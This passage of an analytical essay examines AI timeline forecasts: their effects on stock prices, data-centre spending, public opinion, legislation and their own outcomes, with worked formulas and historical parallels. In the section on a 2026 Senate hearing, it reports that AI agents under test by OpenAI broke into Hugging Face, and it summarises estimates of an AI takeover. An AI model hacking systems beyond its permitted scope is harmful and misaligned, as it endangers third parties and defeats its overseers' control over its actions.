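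DoorDash is a better test, because the essay named it as a victim and it faced no comparable product announcement. An event study, the standard method here, subtracts the price change that the market's movement would normally produce and examines the rest. If DoorDash usually moves one and a half times as much as the S&P 500, a 1% fall in the index accounts for 1.5 points of DoorDash's 6.6% fall. The remaining five points or so are the most plausible estimate of the essay's effect, though general anxiety about AI that day may account for some of them. A full study would compare all the companies the essay named with similar ones it left out, and check whether prices moved as people began to share the essay.

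Even if the essay caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, investors needn't have found it very convincing. If the scenario would cut the index by 38%, investors could justify a 1% fall by raising the scenario's probability by less than three percentage points. Calling the essay a scenario doesn't prevent this, because a reader who had never considered the possibility and now gives it a 3% chance has a good reason to sell a few shares.

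FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that the essay itself probably mattered little, because investors already owned so many AI-related shares, at such high prices, that any credible bad story could have made them sell. This seems likely for the market as a whole, but it doesn't explain why a delivery company's shares fell so far.

Shah, who co-wrote the essay, already held short positions that it did not disclose. Someone who believed its argument would naturally have invested that way, but readers of what was labelled a thought experiment had no way of knowing about the positions. They might have read it more sceptically if they had known.

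Citadel Securities, a trading firm that Griffin also founded, answered the essay within days. Its analyst Frank Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by about 11% over the year, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement having begun. He expected adoption to follow an S-curve that slows as it meets practical obstacles. He also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would require so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some jobs. He thought AI should lower prices and raise real incomes, as earlier inventions did, because it lets an economy produce more.

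The job figures are good evidence about early 2026 but can't rule out a crisis in 2028. The argument about incomes addresses the scenario's central claim. When a machine replaces a worker, the lost salary becomes someone else's profit or a lower price for customers, so total spending falls only if the people who gain spend much less than the worker did. That can happen for a while, especially if wealthy shareholders save most of their gains. But the essay's scenario requires it to continue for two years without governments or central banks doing enough to stop it. A trading firm has an interest in how clients see the market, so Flight's argument deserves the same scrutiny as Citrini's.

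### When internet traffic "doubled every 100 days"

In the late 1990s, investors accepted a trend without checking it on a larger scale. Executives at UUNet, which ran one of the main networks carrying internet traffic and belonged to the telecom company WorldCom, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in its April 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, and the claim spread through the press and the industry.

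Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, tried to measure the traffic that same year. They found that it had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new, but had since slowed to roughly one doubling a year. The difference is enormous:

| Growth | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | About 12.5 times | About 25,000 times |
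| Doubling every year | 2 times | 16 times |

Telecom companies laid cable for something closer to the first row than the second. They also learned to send many more signals down each fibre, which multiplied the capacity they already had. In 2002 most of the installed fibre was unused, and WorldCom and another network builder, Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told senators that July that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

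The traffic claim was one of several causes. A 1996 law had opened the industry to new competitors, investors were eager to lend to them, and WorldCom was falsifying its accounts. Even companies that knew the true growth rate might have built too much, because each hoped to win customers from the others. But the claim made all the companies' plans look compatible, because if demand grew more than twelvefold a year, there would be enough for everyone.

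A sceptical investor could have tested the claim without private data. Even if the number of internet users had doubled every year, a twelvefold annual rise in traffic would have required each of them to use about six times as much data as the year before. Most people then connected through telephone modems, whose speeds were improving far more slowly. The claim survived partly because outsiders couldn't see UUNet's traffic data, and anyone who tries to check Anthropic's figures on research automation today has the same problem.

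AI forecasters who use METR's time horizon have a better-documented trend than telecom investors did, but they can still repeat the investors' mistake of using a growth rate after it has changed. Excess capacity may also cost more this time. Fibre lasts for decades, so much of the surplus was eventually useful for broadband and video. But AI chips lose most of their value within several years, so a company that builds five years too early may have to replace them.

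### Timelines in data-centre budgets

Most companies justify their data centres by citing customer demand. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have repeatedly told investors that they cannot supply all the computing power people want to buy. But some executives have also cited AGI or superintelligence, and a few have explained how its expected arrival date affects their spending.

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the Stargate project, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. OpenAI presented it as a step towards AGI, but the announcement gave no date for reaching AGI, so it doesn't show how much of the planned investment depended on expecting AGI soon.

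Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had built for five, he said, it would miss the most important technology in history. The next month, he told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should build early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If it came later, he said, Meta could use the extra computers in its existing business and build more slowly for a while.

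This reasoning doesn't require Zuckerberg to think the early date likely. Let $W$ be the money a company wastes if it builds early and superintelligence comes late, and $L$ what it loses if it builds late and superintelligence comes early. Building early is the better choice when the probability $p$ of early arrival satisfies

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

If Meta would waste $200 billion by building early when a forecast is wrong, but lose $1 trillion (an invented figure) by waiting when it is right, it should build early whenever the forecast has more than about a 17% chance of being right. A forecast can therefore justify a huge budget even for a company that thinks the forecast is probably wrong.

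Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that the companies expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it. Zuckerberg's argument is a reason to take that uncertainty seriously. Spending on this scale shows that managers consider rapid progress possible and want to be ready for it, but they may still think slower progress is more likely.

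The risk of bankruptcy changes a company's calculation. In February 2026 Amodei said on Patel's podcast that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but that he couldn't buy computing power on the assumption that this would continue, because the company would fail if the growth came one year late. His public timeline is among the shortest of any executive's, yet he was budgeting for a later date. The threshold in the formula rises to 50% when $W$ is as large as $L$, and managers may want to be surer still when overbuilding would destroy the company.

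Anthropic has since become either much less cautious or much more confident. Its offering document listed $900.9 billion of commitments, about 11 times its annual revenue at the time. Most of that money is due after the date by which Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect to know whether their forecasts were right.

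## How forecasts affect the public, policy and their own outcome

Most people who hear an AI forecast don't build data centres or manage funds, but it may still lead them to worry more, vote differently or choose another career. If enough of them persuade governments to act, AI may also arrive earlier or later than forecast.

### What the public expects

The public expects slower progress than experts do, at least on one well-defined question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public expected AI to do day-long software tasks reliably by 2037, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

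The gap between expert and public forecasts almost disappears when the question is about consciousness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that in 2023 the median US adult expected sentient AI even sooner, within five years. The public has no single AI timeline to compare with the experts', because someone can think a chatbot is nearly conscious and still doubt that it could do a day's programming.

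More surveys ask about AI's dangers than about its timeline. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, and 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% said the same about the risk to the average American. The public is more pessimistic about jobs than AI experts are. When the Pew Research Center asked both groups in 2024 about the next 20 years, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

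Worry about AI in the US had risen before the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so the scenario can't explain that rise. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Its report, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, found more worry than in 2023 but little change since the summer of 2024.

The results of policy polls depend heavily on the choices offered. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that most preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules. Both organisations campaign for tighter control of AI, but the AI Policy Institute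 tested whether changing the wording changed its results, which most advocacy polls don't do.

### Whether dates and warnings change minds

The most direct test of whether a short timeline alarms people found almost no effect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. The design was based on the theory, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, that how near an event seems affects how people judge its risks. An early date should therefore have worried them more, but it made no significant difference. According to ScienceBlog, respondents accepted that automation might come a little sooner than they had thought, but their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic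 income barely changed.

This result rules out only large effects. With about 610 people in each group and half of them in favour of a policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a three-point rise in support, which is enough to matter in politics. One paragraph is also much less exposure than an hour spent reading *AI 2027*.

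In one odd result from the experiment, people who read the 2060 date worried more about losing jobs. Perhaps they found 2060 easier to believe than 2026, which was less than three years away. The result could also be due to chance, since measuring more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant.

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, at least immediately after reading them. The headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which some critics of such warnings had feared they would. Readers were still more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

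Campaigners have noticed the same preference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on about 1,000 people. Messages about threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least.

Expressing an opinion takes little effort, so researchers would ideally measure what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and also recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted governments to intervene. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in any of the three countries.

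Evidence that forecasts change how people save, study or work is so far mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Forbes interviewed a student who had left MIT, partly because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. But journalists went looking for such people, and nobody has counted those who heard the same forecasts and carried on as before. If millions of people had stopped saving for this reason, interest rates should have risen on news of AI progress, but US bond yields have tended to fall on such news.

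### *AI 2027* in politics

*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance within weeks. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, who was Kokotajlo. The Guardian, as retold by Antena 3, reported only that Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027*, while Axios' *First look* (2026) states that he read it.

Reading *AI 2027* did not make Vance favour a slowdown. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. *AI 2027* presents a race with China as dangerous, but a reader can accept that there is a race without accepting that it is dangerous. Vance would also have known about competition with China without reading it.

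The scenario's influence on Congress is harder to trace. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members of a House committee on China at a 2025 hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill called the AGI Safety Act, and Jill Tokuda asked about artificial superintelligence as an existential threat. Neither mentioned *AI 2027* in those remarks, and both could have learned the terms from company executives, who were making similar predictions.

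*AI 2027* included a statement that it was neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, but by 2026 the forecasters were campaigning themselves. The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2040* plan in July 2026 and proposed rules for American companies in August. People who want governments to slow AI down now have a political reason to prefer short timelines, in addition to whatever evidence they have.

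Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his opening remarks, which he published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters can quickly update a website, but the earlier estimate remains in the Senate's records.

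The senators held the hearing more because of an incident than a forecast. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the senators wanted to know who should be liable. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicted that companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the senators then disagreed about China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that America would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts its own internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

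Two weeks earlier, senators were due to attend a private briefing organised by Bernie Sanders. One of the speakers was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report was once the most influential AI timeline. Stan (2026) introduced her in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* as an investigator of the Hugging Face attack.

Kokotajlo also spoke at a New York City Council hearing in October, where he again called for more transparency and slower development, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). The council was considering protection for whistleblowers and a city-run "kill switch". Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said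 she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. She is right when a precaution has few downsides, but before taking one with large downsides, such as halting AI development for years, lawmakers would reasonably want to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

IFP, a Washington think tank, makes the most cautious use of these forecasts. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, it accepts that AI companies are progressing rapidly towards automating their research, but says the resulting speed-up and its risks are much less well understood. It still recommends some preparation, partly because frightened voters might otherwise push governments into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. On this view, officials should respond to the public's reaction to AI even if they doubt the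 forecast dates.

### The warnings of November 2026

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward and also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development. They feared that China could steal the method for building a Superhuman AI Researcher.

In the same week, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. 80,000 Hours published a transcript. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events and nobody could stop them. He also said that no model or comparable past event supports a specific probability. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin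 flip if companies built AI by the fastest and easiest route, but he hoped they wouldn't and that the chance would therefore be much lower.

His most quoted sentence was that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. This implies a rough probability. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If $q$ is the chance that a typical listener dies in an AI accident, and a quarter of those who don't will die of cancer, the sentence is true only if

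$$q > 0.25(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.2.$$

In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to a Gizmodo article cited in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Those numbers fit the sentence if much of the danger comes later or if he had become more worried since. He didn't give new numbers, and "high risk" could describe either 15% or 50%.

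Christiano's warning lost its conditions as it spread. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduced the lectures by urging listeners to help "drive this risk down from 50%", although Christiano had given that figure for a path he didn't expect companies to take. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported that many people would most likely die from an AI accident in the near future, but Christiano had compared causes of death without saying when most of his listeners would die.

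Sceptical readers had several reasons for dismissing the warnings, some better than others. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) called eye-rolling the natural reaction because the AI industry had already produced so many grand prophecies, but it advised readers to listen this time. Past exaggeration is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a poor reason to ignore the evidence Christiano gave, some of which concerned agents that had already hacked a company.

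Others suspected a financial motive. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, but thought it cynical to see money as the only motive. Antena 3 reported a more substantial objection from Gary Marcus. He accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. To settle that disagreement, each side would have to spell out the steps by which something like a hacked server could lead to the loss of civilisation. Christiano devoted much of his second lecture to this.

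The forecasters' tone put off some people who were willing to believe them. Wennerberg complained that they buried the threat to human existence under paragraphs of dry qualifiers, and he suspected that some of them find the apocalypse exciting. The qualifiers that make a forecast honest also make it sound less serious, so a forecaster who drops them may get more attention for a less honest forecast.

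Changing a forecast's dates also causes trouble. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed. The project has since moved its dates earlier twice, and someone who follows only the headlines could easily conclude that the dates mean nothing.

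Many people who neither believed nor rejected the warnings couldn't see what to do about them. The Business Times observed that the average person has no power over AI policy, so even a rational response looks like complacency. This may also help explain Menon and Zhang's result, since a predicted date gives people a reason to worry but no action to take.

Readers who were already following AI closely reacted more strongly. Zvi worried that some of them had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He advised choosing plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

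Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams reports that after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, issued his own warning, Sanders repeated his call and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that action couldn't wait until 2027. Will Fithian, one of the two statisticians who had checked METR's time horizons, called for an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the same warnings by saying that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. Her claim is as confident as any in *AI 2027*, and she gave no probability or date either.

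### How a forecast can change the outcome

If politicians like these succeed, the forecasts will have helped to prevent what they predicted. Social scientists call the effect of a forecast on its own outcome reflexivity, and it can make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had described the opposite in 1936, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. The prediction encouraged workers to organise unions, which helped to keep it from coming true.

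Moore's law shows how a forecast can become a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted this would continue. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies that made equipment for chip factories could then plan their next machines for the year when customers would need them. By 1996 Moore was calling the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

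But the roadmap couldn't guarantee that engineers would meet its targets. In the 2010s Intel fell years behind schedule on a new generation of chips, although the industry knew when they were due. A forecast can speed up progress that is technically possible by getting people to invest at the same time. An AI timeline may encourage simultaneous investment in data centres in this way and still prove wrong if the remaining problems need an idea that nobody has had.

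Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described in the 1990s how a promise about a technology turns into a requirement. Researchers promise a result to get support, others come to accept it as possible, and soon companies and governments feel they must pursue it or be left behind. Zuckerberg's argument for building data centres early follows this pattern closely.

In a 2006 review of research on such expectations, Van Lente, Mads Borup and other colleagues noted that the scientists closest to a technology are often more aware of its uncertainties than people further away, who see only the promise. That fits the way the qualifiers disappeared from Christiano's lectures. It fits AI as a whole less well, because some of the boldest predicted dates come from people inside the companies.

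Even warnings about AI can speed up its development. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but many people at the leading AI companies did take up the subject because of such warnings.

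### A small model

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and other computer scientists made the idea more precise by studying predictions that change the data later used to test them. For example, a navigation app that predicts a clear road will send more cars down it. The researchers looked for stable predictions, which remain the best available after people have reacted to them.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it. Suppose also that each ten points of probability in a published forecast $f$ lead governments to take precautions that lower the chance by five points. The chance after publication is

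$$p = 0.6 - 0.5f.$$

Publishing the original 60% forecast lowers the chance to 30%. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 30%, governments relax and the chance rises to 45%. Publishing 45% lowers it to 37.5%, and publishing 37.5% raises it to about 41%. With further corrections, the forecast settles at 40%, the only figure that stays accurate once published.

Now suppose instead that the event has only a 20% chance when nobody expects it, and that a forecast attracts investment that makes it more likely:

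$$p = 0.2 + 0.5f.$$

The stable forecast is again 40%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the first helped to prevent the event and the second helped to cause it. You therefore can't tell from a good track record whether a forecaster's publications did harm or good.

Reflexivity also weakens the Brier score's reward for honesty. In the first case, publishing 40% gives an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 42.5% gives a slightly better score, 0.239, because it makes the event a little less likely and so easier to predict. That gain is tiny, but someone who mainly wants to prevent the event has a much stronger reason to exaggerate, because publishing 100% would cut its chance to 10%. Their expected Brier score would then be a very poor 0.9, and readers who noticed the exaggeration would probably react less to the next warning.

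The 0.5 in both equations is invented. For AI, nobody knows how large the effect is, or even whether it is positive or negative. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 might persuade Sanders's colleagues to vote for a pause. It might also strengthen the resolve of senators who share Ernst's view that America has to get there first.

### If AI development slows

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced AI development. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they had not yet done so in any meaningful way. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to something like 10%. If the computing power for research had been tripling every year, this fivefold cut would return it to its level about a year and a half earlier.

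Suppose the companies deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount in early 2027, and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared by December. The missed date would not count against the November forecast, which assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". It wouldn't support the forecast either, because something else, such as diminishing returns in research, might have delayed the event anyway.

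Kokotajlo proposed that outsiders could recognise a real slowdown if the trends in progress towards automated AI research at the two companies bent downwards. Trends can bend for other reasons, so the evidence would be stronger if the bend came soon after the companies moved their computers to other work, and if developers that had not slowed down stayed on the old trend. Outsiders would need far more data from the companies than they have now to check either point.

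Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public changed their behaviour. Britain went into lockdown a week later. Critics have since compared the 510,000 with the much lower number of deaths in the first wave, even though the estimate was for a country where nobody reacted. Nobody can rerun 2020 without the lockdown, but researchers could still test parts of the model, such as the share of infected people who died.

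### Forecasts with conditions attached

A conditional forecast separates what is technically possible from what people will choose to do. A forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance by a certain date "on progress as fast as technically feasible" and only 10% if governments slow it down. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

An official deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60% and the 10%, while an investor who can't influence the decision needs the 45%. Two forecasters may agree about everything yet publish 60% and 45% because they are answering different questions.

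Conditions also make a forecast much harder to test. A forecaster who assumes that companies will develop AI as fast as is technically feasible can explain away almost any missed date, because shortages of money, chips or electricity, or pauses for safety testing, always slow companies down. The AI Futures Project's condition is easier to meet, but readers could still argue about whether a delay of several weeks at one company was "substantial". Christiano's 50-50 estimate is nearly impossible to test, since he doesn't expect companies to take the path it assumes.

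A less obvious problem arises because governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without intervention, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives on time in 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, which makes 50% overall. Now suppose governments step in during 60% of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. Slow cases then make up most of those without a slowdown, and in this group the researcher arrives on time only

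$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.7} \approx 33\%$$

of the time. A forecaster who correctly said 50% "if nobody intervened" would look overconfident, because the cases that would have proved them right are the ones in which somebody did.

Forecasters can reduce these problems by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown and who would decide whether one had happened. They could define it, for example, as "at least two of the three leading companies cut computing power for AI research by half for six months". They can also publish a probability for each case and for the slowdown itself, so that at least some of their numbers can be checked against what happens. Short-range predictions help too, because they can often be graded before governments have time to act. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited its readers to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues,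 AI's effect on programmers' speed and public opinion about AI. Most of those predictions can be graded in early 2027, even if a pause has begun by then.
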